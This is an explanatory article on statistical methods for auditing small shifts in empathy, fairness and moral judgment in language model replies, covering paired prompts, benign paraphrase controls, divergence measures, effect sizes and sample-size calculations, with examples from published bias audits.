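# Measuring Small Shifts in Empathy, Fairness and Moral Judgment in Language Model Outputs, and Deciding When They Cause Harm

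## Paired responses and what it means for them to shift

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text piece by piece and pick each piece partly at random from a set of likely continuations, so their replies to the same request vary from run to run. Replies also vary when the request changes, such as in the user's name or the phrasing of a sentence, and when a company updates the model. Researchers who audit these systems want to know whether such changes make replies warmer or colder, treat some people worse than others, or alter the moral judgments in them. Deciding whether such a difference causes harm is a separate and often harder problem.

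Suppose someone writes to a chatbot that they have stopped sleeping, that work feels pointless and that they no longer answer their friends. Two copies of the message are identical except that one begins "I'm straight." and the other begins "I'm gay." The reply to the first is "That sounds exhausting. What has been weighing on you most?" The reply to the second is the same, except that it adds "especially when people close to you may not accept who you are" after "exhausting". Both replies are kind, but the second suggests a cause of the distress that the writer never mentioned.

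That exchange is invented, but Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on a large scale in *CompAIssionate Other*. They took 1,307 social media posts about distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm and made versions of each that began with a one-sentence disclosure of the writer's identity, covering nine marginalized identities and four majority ones. Control versions either described the writer only as a student or a teacher or had no added sentence. Every version went to six models. On the posts about suicide, the models recognized the risk and pointed to crisis services at broadly similar rates for majority and marginalized identities. Several models, however, more often attributed the distress to identity-related adversity when the writer had disclosed a marginalized identity, a difference that an auditor would miss by counting only referrals to crisis services.

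*Paired responses* are two outputs produced either from inputs that differ in one chosen respect or by two model versions given the same input. The *targeted edit* is the change under study, which here is the added sentence.

### Changed attributes, changed wordings, changed versions

In the example, the pair differs in a personal attribute of the user. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) calls fairness toward the user first-person fairness, and studies it by varying the user name that ChatGPT has on record. The attribute can also belong to a third person whom the model assesses. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave five models 9,346 emergency department cases in two versions, one with a female patient and one with a male, and asked for an urgency level from 1 (resuscitate) to 5 (not urgent). The attribute can be stated or implied. *Can AI Relate*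 (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) altered posts asking for mental health support so that some stated "I am a 32yo Black woman" and others only mentioned wearing "my natural hair".

Other pairs keep the people fixed and change the wording or framing. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Small surface edits, such as dropping a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, which is about as often as the models contradicted themselves when asked again about an unchanged post. Retelling the same conflict in a different narrative voice altered 24.3%. Some edits changed more than the wording, such as adding a line saying that most people the narrator had talked to thought the narrator overreacted. Other people's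 opinions are weak evidence about what happened, so a model that changes its verdict in response may be behaving sensibly.

A change of model version is the hardest case to interpret because so much changes at once. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users protested that the newer models had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) sent identical scripted messages to GPT-4o and two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, in 14 emotionally difficult conversations. Their own automated scoring tool gave the three models average empathy scores of 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 out of 10, differences that chance could easily produce. Users may have been reacting to something other than empathy, as Keeman and Keeman conclude, or the scale may be too coarse to detect a loss of empathy, since all three models scored near its top.

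Even a clear difference between those three models would not show what caused it, because they differ in size and type as well as age. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024) draw conclusions about the effects of training only when two models share the same base weights, the numbers fixed in a model's initial training. They describe differences between companies' models without attributing them to training.

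### Why one pair proves little

Eloundou and colleagues give the example of "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When asked to suggest 5 projects for ECE, ChatGPT sometimes offered teaching projects and sometimes engineering ones, in proportions that depended on whether the user's name sounded female or male. A single reply about teaching to a user with a woman's name would not show that the name affected the answer, because a user with a man's name might have received the same reply on the next run. Replacing "5" with "some" in the request made the proportions the same for both names.

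A *shift* is therefore a property of many pairs. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, write it as an average:

τ(a) = E[Y(s, a) − Y(s, ∅)]

Here s is a message, a is an attribute such as the user's age group, Y is the score of the reply, and ∅ marks the version with no attribute stated. E is the average over all messages. The result is the average difference in score between the two replies in each pair.

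The subtraction keeps the sign, so the result shows which way the replies moved, but it can also hide a lot of movement. Here are four invented pairs, with each reply scored for warmth from 0 to 10.

| Pair | Reply to description A | Reply to description B | B minus A | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
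| Average | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2.5 |

Every reply changed, by 2.5 points on average, but the signed average is zero. An auditor who reported only the signed average would conclude that the description made no difference. The last column is an unsigned measure, which records how much outputs differ but not in which direction.

For categorical answers the simplest unsigned measure is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the answer changes. It misses movement that stops short of a different answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that a model's probability of answering "yes" can fall from 0.95 to 0.85 without a single flip in the preferred answer. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* does register the change. It compares each of two probability distributions, P and Q, with their average M:

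JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of P(k) × log₂(P(k)/M(k)) over all possible answers k. The second term uses Q in place of P. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no answer in common. For the drop from 0.95 to 0.85, it is about 0.02 bits.

The triage audit shows that, on real data, a model with a much higher flip rate can have a much weaker directional bias. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the two versions of a case different urgency levels in 12.0% of pairs. It rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man, or in roughly eight of every hundred pairs compared with four for the man. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super flipped in 43.8% of pairs but leaned only slightly, and against men. It rated the woman as less urgent in about 21 of every hundred pairs and the man in about 23.

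Young and Matthews then removed name, age and gender from every case. The two texts in each pair should now have been the same, so any remaining flips look like run-to-run instability. DeepSeek's flip rate barely changed, at 11.9%, while its lean against women disappeared. Nemotron's flip rate rose to 63.5%. Most of the original flips in these two models were probably not responses to gender. Random variation cancels out of a signed average over enough pairs, but it keeps an unsigned average, such as the flip rate, above zero even when the edit has no effect.

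### Empathy, fairness and moral judgment as things to measure

Empathy here means empathy expressed in text. Malik and colleagues state that language models have no internal state with which to experience an emotion, but the measurements don't depend on whether that is true. Like Gabriel and colleagues, they score replies using EPITOME, which rates three features from 0 to 2: whether the reply expresses warmth or concern, whether it conveys an understanding of the person's experience, and whether it asks about what the person has left unsaid. "Everything will be fine" counts as weak warmth and "I feel really sad for you" as strong, whether a person or a model wrote it. On the warmth scale, GPT-4's replies averaged 1.28 when the post named a Black woman, 1.42 when it named a White woman and 1.39 when it was unaltered. These averages come from only eleven original posts, so they illustrate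 the size of difference at issue but are weak evidence that a difference exists.

Fairness is a comparison between people, so a single reply has no fairness score. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition that suits paired responses, under which a model is fair with respect to an attribute if its output stays the same whenever two inputs differ only in that attribute. Group definitions instead require outcomes to be equal on average across groups, and the two kinds of definition can give different results for the same model. DeepSeek leaned against women in the triage cases, but the share of patients rated urgent differed by only 2.4 percentage points between the sexes, within the 5 points that Young and Matthews had set beforehand as acceptable. Because fairness is already measured as a difference,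 checking whether a new model version is less fair means comparing two gaps, one for each version.

A moral judgment can take the form of a verdict (the narrator was at fault), a rating (how wrong the act was, from 1 to 7) or a piece of advice, and the form can change the result. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva required a verdict from a fixed list, the models put the narrator alone at fault in 38.2% of cases. The figure was 9.2% when the researchers supplied only the story and had another model sort the free-form replies into the same categories. There is usually no agreed right answer to check either figure against, so a shift in moral judgment shows that outputs changed, but not whether they got better or worse.

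### Mean, spread, effect size and interval

One comparison can explain the four statistical terms that recur in this literature. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) sent each of 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-70B under eight descriptions of the user. They scored how positive the language of each reply was, from −1 to +1. For each request, we can subtract the score of LLaMA's reply to a younger immigrant man from the score of its reply to an older immigrant woman. The *mean*, or average, of these 30 differences was −0.20.

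The 30 differences had a mean of −0.20 and a *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely values typically scatter around their mean, of about 0.5. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives an *effect size* known as Cohen's d, here −0.39, which expresses the shift in units of the ordinary variation between requests. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of this size means that the woman's reply is less positive for about 65% of requests and the man's for the other 35%. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. These labels describe the size of the shift relative to that variation, not its consequences.

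A *confidence interval* estimates how much the mean might vary with a different sample of requests. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues drew 30 requests at random from their 30, allowing repeats, and recalculated the mean. They did this 10,000 times and kept the middle 95% of the results, which ran from −0.38 to −0.01. The data are therefore compatible with a sizeable difference or almost none, though the interval narrowly excludes zero.

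Even that last point needs caution. The study compared 28 pairs of descriptions on four measures for two models, making 224 comparisons, and singled out the largest gaps. If the descriptions had no effect, about eleven comparisons would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, on average. The paper does not correct for this and describes its findings as exploratory.

### Four questions to keep apart

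Two runs of the same prompt often produce different texts, so a difference between outputs counts as a change only if it is larger than repetition alone would produce. The amount of variation from repetition depends on the model. GPT-4.1 returned the same moral verdict all three times for 96.1% of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's stories, while DeepSeek V3 did so for 86.6%.

A shift between paired responses may not come from the factor being tested, because every edit to a prompt changes something else too. Yang and colleagues found that a harmless paraphrase can flip about as many answers as changing the patient's gender. Edits can also bundle two factors together, as in the triage study, where the swap replaced both the gender and the first name. When Young and Matthews changed the gender alone, DeepSeek still leaned against women, by 1.57 to 1, but the lean of Google's Gemini-3-Flash vanished,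 so gender alone produced a lean in only one of the two models.

Someone has to decide how large a shift must be to matter. More data can't settle this, because it makes ever smaller shifts detectable. With over nine thousand pairs, Nemotron's slight lean against men is statistically distinguishable from no lean, but that doesn't establish whether the lean is more than an emergency department could tolerate. Parziale and colleagues make the threshold part of the test, as a number the tester writes down before running it. That number has to be based on how people use the model.

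*Is anyone worse off?* Differences are sometimes appropriate. A patient's age affects how urgent a case is, and someone who mentions their religion may want advice that takes it into account. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine how the differences they measured affect people in the real world, and any answer depends on what counts as harm. The answer may also differ between users. In Keeman and Keeman's script about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognizing the crisis during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In their script about panic attacks, GPT-4o did better at avoiding unsafe advice, scoring 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

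## Separating a real shift from sensitivity to wording

Changing "he" to "she" in a patient's notes changes both the patient's gender and the wording, and language models often react to wording changes that carry no relevant information. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens using 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, after removing those in which gender matters clinically. When they swapped every gendered word, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. When they kept gender the same and had another model reword one randomly chosen sentence, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.1%. If the two edits had the same effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

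A larger version, with 70 billion weights, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. Chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, so gender probably affects this model. An auditor who looked only at the gender swap would report a flip rate of 7.4%, but that is only 1.4 percentage points more than the rate for rewording.

### Every edit is a bundle

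The argument behind this comparison comes from causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Measuring the effect of gender on a model's answer assumes that it doesn't matter how the text expresses gender. A writer can put "male" in the first line, change the pronouns or change the name. Each of these also alters the grammar, word frequency and whatever else the model associates with the words. The measured effect therefore depends on which words express gender, so "the effect of gender" has no single value.

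*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of this kind in Claude 2.0's yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The model favored non-white applicants over white ones, and the gap was much larger when the prompt stated their race than when it only gave a name that suggested it. A name is a weaker signal of race, so wording may not fully explain the difference.

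One response is to narrow the edit until all its versions have the same effect. Another is to repeat the test in many wordings and check that the result holds. Yang and colleagues compare the targeted edit with a *benign edit*, one that should not affect the answer, and test whether the targeted edit changes the model's answers more than the benign one does.

The comparison is fair only if the benign edit changes about as much text as the targeted one. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in 100 patient descriptions, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home, and when they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore understate the effect of the swap, and comparing a heavy rewrite with a light paraphrase would overstate the effect of the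 rewrite. To match the edits, they measure the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes, then have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original, in up to 50 attempts, until it has changed the same share to within half a percentage point. In a message from a patient whose arms hurt when she sneezed, the gender swap changed a single token, so the matching paraphrase only changed "somewhat" to "fairly".

Besides paraphrasing, Yang and colleagues tried adding an irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." In their triage audit, Young and Matthews included an edit closer to the targeted one, replacing the patient's name with another typical of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. This controls for the effect of changing a name, which a paraphrase elsewhere in the text does not.

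### Measuring how far the answers moved

The flip rate counts changed answers. *Mutual information* measures how well the answer before an edit predicts the answer after it:

MI = Σ p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of prompts with answer a before the edit and b after it, p(a) and p(b) are the overall shares of those answers, and the sum covers every combination. A high value can mean that answers are stable. If half the answers are "yes", half are "no" and none change, mutual information is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if every answer reverses, because the old answer still predicts the new one perfectly.

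The *phi coefficient* distinguishes these two cases. It is the ordinary correlation between the answers before and after, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0:

φ = [p(yes, yes) × p(no, no) − p(yes, no) × p(no, yes)] / √[p(yes before) × p(no before) × p(yes after) × p(no after)]

It equals 1 when every answer stays the same, 0 when the old and new answers are unrelated, and −1 when every answer reverses.

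Flip rate, mutual information and phi all use only the model's final answers. The Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergences use the probabilities behind them. When the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, as in the earlier example, the average distribution M gives "yes" 0.90 and "no" 0.10, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence works out as follows:

KL(P‖M) = 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.024

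KL(Q‖M) = 0.85 × log₂(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.10) ≈ 0.018

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × 0.024 + ½ × 0.018 ≈ 0.021 bits

An auditor can also compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence directly between the two distributions, but its value depends on their order and has no upper limit. The divergence is 0.073 bits from the original to the new distribution and 0.101 bits in the other direction.

Neither divergence shows whether "yes" became more or less likely. For that, Yang and colleagues use a *regression coefficient*, β:

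Δᵢ = β × dᵢ + εᵢ

For prompt i, d is +1 for an edit in one direction, such as male to female, and −1 for the reverse. Δ is the difference in an answer's log-odds between the targeted and benign versions. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability to the alternative's. If the answer's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.85, its log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.73, a change of −1.21. ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. If equally many edits go in each direction, any drift that affects all edited texts alike cancels out of β.

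The statistical test depends on the measure. For the divergences, Yang and colleagues subtract each prompt's divergence after the benign edit from its divergence after the targeted edit, then test whether the average difference is above zero. Flip rate, mutual information and phi each give one number for a whole set of prompts, so the team redraws the set at random 1,000 times to see how much the difference between the two edits varies.

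### Published findings set against a paraphrase

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, reported that models are more sensitive than clinicians to a patient's gender and style of writing. They asked four models and 36 medical students whether patients could manage at home, should come to a clinic, and needed resources such as tests or a referral. The students' answers to the original and edited patient descriptions had higher mutual information, which the researchers interpreted as greater stability.

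That measure is a weak basis for the comparison because mutual information cannot exceed the variety in the answers. If 99 of 100 answers are "yes" and none change, mutual information is only 0.08 bits. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so mutual information on those two questions would have been low even if no edit had changed an answer.

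Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 3.1 models, using 100 patient descriptions and the same four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "sort of", and adding "colorful" exclamations and intensifiers. With three questions and five measures, this made 120 tests against the matched paraphrase. To limit false alarms, they applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual 5% threshold by 12, the number of tests for each measure and model.

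Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, all of them for the colorful edit on the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, that edit flipped answers 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. Length may account for part of this difference. The colorful edit of a 58-token message about sneezing made 222 token changes, while the closest acceptable paraphrase made only 142. Most mismatches were far smaller, and half of the colorful edits had a paraphrase with at least 97% as many token changes. No gender edit produced a significant excess on either model.

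Comparing an edit only with repetition of the original prompt is clearly too lenient a test. When Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to every prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed the answers more than repeating the original prompt did. But 12 of those 14 did not change the answers significantly more than a paraphrase did. Wording may not explain all 12, because the two tests use different statistics and the paraphrase test is more demanding.

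In the triage audit, Young and Matthews ran 500 identical cases twice through Gemini-3-Flash, and 0.4% of the urgency levels changed, compared with 11.7% after the gender swap. Randomness can't explain a gap that large, but sensitivity to wording might. They had decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation, but on MedQA, a paraphrase alone raised both models' flip rates above 5%.

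In one study of pain treatment, the original finding was about race. *Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) used 50 descriptions of patients who should receive pain medication, filled in each with eight combinations of race and gender, and recorded the probability that a model would refuse treatment. For GPT-3, that probability averaged 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for White men. Yang and colleagues repeated the study on GPT-2, the other model *Q-Pain* tested, and found significant differences in 5 of the 28 possible pairs of groups. In three of the five, the model was more likely to refuse treatment to Asian men.

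Paraphrasing also changed GPT-2's refusal probability significantly in 18 of the 28 comparisons, including four of those five. This alone doesn't show that wording caused the racial differences, since two effects can both be significant and still differ in size. A regression that compared Asian with White men directly is better evidence. The estimated shift in the log-odds of treatment was −0.087 when the benign edit was an added sentence, but −0.004, indistinguishable from zero, when it was a matched paraphrase. Two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, showed no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian men compared with either benign edit.

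### Could the comparison detect a real effect?

Because so many null results could mean the test was too strict, Yang and colleagues ran a positive control in which they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed 87% of its answers and the larger one 96%, while paraphrases changed almost none. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significantly larger change than a paraphrase produced, and the fifth, Kullback-Leibler divergence, was barely significant at the 5% level.

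Both controls are easy cases, so Yang and colleagues simulated smaller effects. They started from the models' real log-odds, added random noise to represent wording, and added further noise to the targeted side. The two divergences reliably detected moderate amounts of extra noise. Flip rate, mutual information and phi mostly stayed near the 5% detection rate expected by chance. When 99 of 100 original answers were "yes", mutual information and phi never detected anything. With no extra noise, the average false alarm rate was 4.3%, close to the intended 5%.

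The simulation is a limited guide to audits of bias because its targeted edit pushes each answer up or down at random, whereas a bias pushes most answers the same way.

### Shifts in one direction

Suppose a paraphrase raises half of a model's warmth scores by one point and lowers the other half by one point, while mentioning the user's religion lowers every score by one point. Both edits change every score by one point, so comparing only the sizes of the changes doesn't distinguish them. But mentioning religion lowers the average warmth score by one point, while the paraphrase leaves it unchanged.

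Yang and colleagues show that a signed measure can detect a shift that barely appears in the rate of changed answers. They asked two Qwen3 models to name the profession of each person in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, balanced by gender, from Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. For Qwen3-32B, changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which was far beyond chance. But swapping the gender changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

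The two figures are compatible because the model usually gave one answer nearly all the probability. The standard deviation of the log-odds across biographies was roughly 15 to 20. Lowering the log-odds by 0.5 reduces a probability of 50% to 38%, but at log-odds of 15 it changes only the seventh decimal place. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess in Qwen3-8B's flip rate was no longer significant, while the divergences and the regression still detected the effect.

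Yang and colleagues re-analyzed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decision scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues built, by running it on the two Llama models. They changed one attribute at a time from a reference person, a 60-year-old white man. On the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a favorable decision by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%. Describing the person as 100 years old lowered the log-odds by 0.72. But none of the 14 contrasts produced a larger change than the matched paraphrase on any of the five measures.

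Those measures capture how much answers changed or how well the old answers predicted the new ones. None of them tests for a consistent tilt toward one group. Yang and colleagues left out the regression because every contrast runs in one direction, away from the reference person. They report the signed averages but do not test them against the paraphrase. They could not distinguish the effect of changing a person's race from that of a paraphrase by how far individual decisions moved. It is still unclear whether the average advantage of 1.00 is also an accident of wording.

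Tamkin and colleagues had addressed that question for Claude 2.0 by rewriting the scenarios in six ways, including as a bulleted list, in emotional language and with typing errors. The bias was larger in the emotional version and smaller in the list, but its direction was the same in every version, so one unlucky phrasing is unlikely to explain it. However, the rewrites kept the same demographic terms, and the re-analysis used different models, so neither study refutes the other.

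Real data can show the same pattern as the invented example about religion. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) measured how strongly ten models preferred stereotyped to counter-stereotyped continuations of the same text, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. He compared 362 English test items with reworded English versions and with translations into seven languages. Scores on individual items varied almost as much after rewording (standard deviation 0.20) as after translation (0.21).

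Rewording never shifted a model's average significantly in 30 tests, but translation into Hindi lowered the average by 0.030 across the ten models, and the drop was significant in eight of them. Kumar kept the sign of each item's change when averaging. To test for significance, he flipped those signs at random 20,000 times and counted how often the average change was as large as the real one.

He also calculates how large the absolute gap between two averages would typically be if there were no real shift. For n items whose changes have a standard deviation of σ, it is about σ × √(2/(πn)), which is 0.008 for his items. Any report of an absolute gap should include the corresponding figure for comparison.

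A signed test also needs a benign edit for comparison, because paraphrases can shift answers in one direction too, as they did with GPT-2's refusals of pain treatment.

### Reading a null result

The benign edit may slightly change the meaning of the text. A "fairly intense ache" could sound slightly worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a doctor might reasonably respond to the difference. The model's reaction to such a paraphrase includes a response to the new meaning, so the baseline for judging the targeted edit is too high and the test can miss a real effect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a null result means only that the targeted edit is indistinguishable from the benign one, not that it has no effect.

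Their samples were also small, with 100 descriptions for MedPerturb, 70 scenarios for DiscrimEval and 50 for Q-Pain. Adding a known shift to data that contain none can show what a test of a given size would miss. When Kumar did this, his test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but one of 0.02 in only 19%.

Finding no gender effect does not make the model safe to use. If a rewording that should not matter changes 14% of its diagnoses, the model is unreliable whether or not gender also affects them.

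### Replies in free text

The two divergences require the probabilities of a fixed set of answers. Some companies don't release these probabilities, and a paragraph of advice has no short list of possible answers. The benign edit still works if each reply has a score, for example for warmth or quality of advice.

The auditor prepares three versions of each message: the original, one with the targeted edit and one with a benign edit of similar length in the same place. If the targeted edit adds a sentence about the writer's identity, the benign edit should add a neutral one, like the student and teacher versions that Goel and colleagues used. The auditor then collects several replies to each version, scores them without knowing which version they answer, and averages the scores. Call the averages for message i Oᵢ for the original, Tᵢ for the targeted edit and Bᵢ for the benign one. The signed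 and unsigned comparisons are:

Signed: (Tᵢ − Oᵢ) − (Bᵢ − Oᵢ) = Tᵢ − Bᵢ

Unsigned: |Tᵢ − Oᵢ| − |Bᵢ − Oᵢ|

The signed comparison, averaged over all messages, shows whether the targeted edit made replies warmer or colder than the benign edit did. The original's scores cancel out of this comparison. The unsigned comparison shows whether the targeted edit moved replies further from the original than the benign edit did, in either direction. It is fair only if both edited versions have the same number of replies, because an average of fewer replies is noisier and so tends to lie further from the original. Scoring errors also add noise.

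Comparison with a benign edit matters most when an auditor reports increases and decreases separately. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds attributes to existing test prompts, for example changing "female employee" to "older female employee". It scores bias in free-text replies from 0 to 100 and reports the average size of the increases and of the decreases separately. Random variation alone would make both averages positive, so each is informative only when compared with the same average for a benign edit.

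Effect sizes for scored replies can mislead too, because Cohen's d for paired replies (d_z) can be large for a tiny change if nearly every reply changes by the same amount. If an edit makes every reply colder by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, and the standard deviation of those changes is 0.05, d_z is −2, which looks like a very large effect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that answer surveys in place of people, therefore also divides the average change by the standard deviation of scores among real respondents. It reports that with 100 simulated respondents, run-to-run noise alone gives d_z an average size of about 0.09.

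An auditor can test whether the replies changed without scoring them. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) draw multiple replies to an original prompt and to an edited version of it. They measure how similar any two replies are with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the similarities among replies to the original prompt with the similarities between those replies and the ones to the edited prompt. Finally, they shuffle the replies between the prompts many times and count how often the divergence is at least as large as it was before shuffling.

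Adding "Act as a doctor" to a medical question for GPT-4 gave a divergence of 0.22, which was not significant, while "Act as a comedian" gave a significant divergence of 0.32. A divergence well above zero can therefore occur without a detectable change. Because the shuffling accounts only for variation between runs, an auditor also has to run the test on a benign edit. Rauba and colleagues did something similar in another experiment. They recorded how often the test detected a change after edits that should make no difference, such as a new patient name, and after edits that should, such as a new cholesterol level. A significant result means the replies differ in ways the embedding captures, but the auditor still needs a score to tell whether they became warmer or colder.

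## How many pairs are needed to see a small shift

An auditor can estimate how many pairs a test needs before collecting any replies. The estimate depends on *power*, the probability that the test detects a shift of a given size if that shift exists. Kumar's translation test, for example, had high power for a shift of 0.06 but low power for one of 0.02. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied the standard sample-size calculation from experimental science to comparisons of two language models, and much current practice is based on it. The same calculation works when one model answers two versions of a prompt.

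### From the size of a shift to the number of pairs

The average difference over n pairs would change slightly with another set of messages. The *standard error* is how much it typically varies from one set to another, and it equals the standard deviation (SD) of the differences divided by √n.

The usual test calls a shift significant when the observed average lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone carries it that far only 5% of the time. If the true shift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all samples would fall short of that threshold. For 80% of samples to pass it, the true shift must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, since 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its middle. The smallest shift that the test detects with 80% power is therefore:

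shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × SD / √n

Solving for n gives the number of pairs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift²

If the true shift is 0.06 on a warmth scale from 0 to 2, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, the test needs 7.84 × 0.36 / 0.0036 = 784 pairs. A shift half as large takes four times as many pairs, 3,136. The standard deviation, which the auditor has to estimate from a pilot or earlier data, matters just as much. If it were 0.9, the test would need 1,764 pairs to detect the 0.06 shift.

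The first equation also gives the smallest shift that a finished study could have reliably detected. With the same assumed standard deviation, that shift is 0.51 points for the eleven posts Gabriel and colleagues used, far more than the 0.14-point difference between their warmth averages for Black and White women.

For yes-or-no answers, each difference is +1, −1 or 0, and SD² equals the flip rate (the share of pairs in which the two answers differ) minus the square of the shift. The same shift therefore takes more pairs to detect in a model that flips more often. Detecting a shift of 2 percentage points takes about 1,950 pairs if the model flips in 10% of them and about 7,830 if it flips in 40%.

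### Why pairing helps

The standard deviation of the differences depends on how closely the two sides of a pair move together:

SD² = SD_A² + SD_B² − 2 × r × SD_A × SD_B

SD_A and SD_B are the standard deviations of the scores on each side, and r is the correlation between them. Some messages draw warm replies whoever sends them, so both scores in a pair tend to be high or low together, and subtraction removes that shared variation. If each side has a standard deviation of 0.6 and r is 0.5, the differences also have a standard deviation of 0.6, as in the example. If the auditor used separate messages for each version, r would be zero and the test would need 1,568 messages per version, which is twice as many replies in total as the paired test. If r is 0.8, the paired test needs only 314 pairs.

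*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that unpaired tests needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as paired tests across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. The paper attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is for paired tests.

Kotawala also describes an easy way to underestimate the number of questions needed by half. Detecting the difference between 65% and 60% accuracy takes 1,028 shared questions when r is 0.3. Common calculators, including G*Power, return 736 per group for an unpaired test, and multiplying that by 1 − r to allow for pairing gives only 515. This is too low because a difference contains the variation in both sets of scores.

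### More replies cannot replace more prompts

Part of the variation in a measured shift comes from the choice of prompts and part from the randomness of each reply. Miller separates the two:

SD² = ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B

Here ω² is the variance of the true shift across prompts, σ² is the variance among repeated replies to one prompt, and K is the number of replies the auditor averages on each side. Suppose each of the three variances in the example is 0.12, so they add up to 0.36 with one reply per side.

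| Replies per side | SD² | Prompts needed | Total replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 784 | 1,568 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 523 | 2,092 |
| 10 | 0.144 | 314 | 6,280 |
| Unlimited | 0.12 | 262 | – |

Extra replies shrink only the last two terms, so an auditor with 200 prompts could not reach 80% power however many replies they collected. Adding new prompts also takes fewer replies in total. Extra replies make sense when suitable prompts are scarce or hard to write.

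Averaging several answers to each question can help a great deal. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the randomness of answers usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. On a set of 164 coding problems, combining pairing with averaging reduced the smallest significant difference between typical models from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Wang tested only tasks with correct answers, so the balance between the two sources of noise may differ for warmth or moral advice.

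Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is a poor substitute for sampling several replies to each prompt. Miller points out that a lower temperature changes the behavior under study and can turn variation between replies into variation between prompts, which averaging those replies cannot remove.

When a test has few prompts, collecting more replies to each one helps little. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Young and Matthews gave models six cases describing patients in acute pain, varying the patient's race and sex. For each comparison, they averaged the differences within each case, then flipped the signs of the six averages in all 64 possible combinations. Even if all six differences point the same way, the original combination and its exact reverse are equally extreme. The *p-value*, the probability of a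 result at least this extreme if there is no shift, therefore cannot fall below 2/64, or 0.031, however many replies they collect. They relied mainly on the 50 Q-Pain cases instead.

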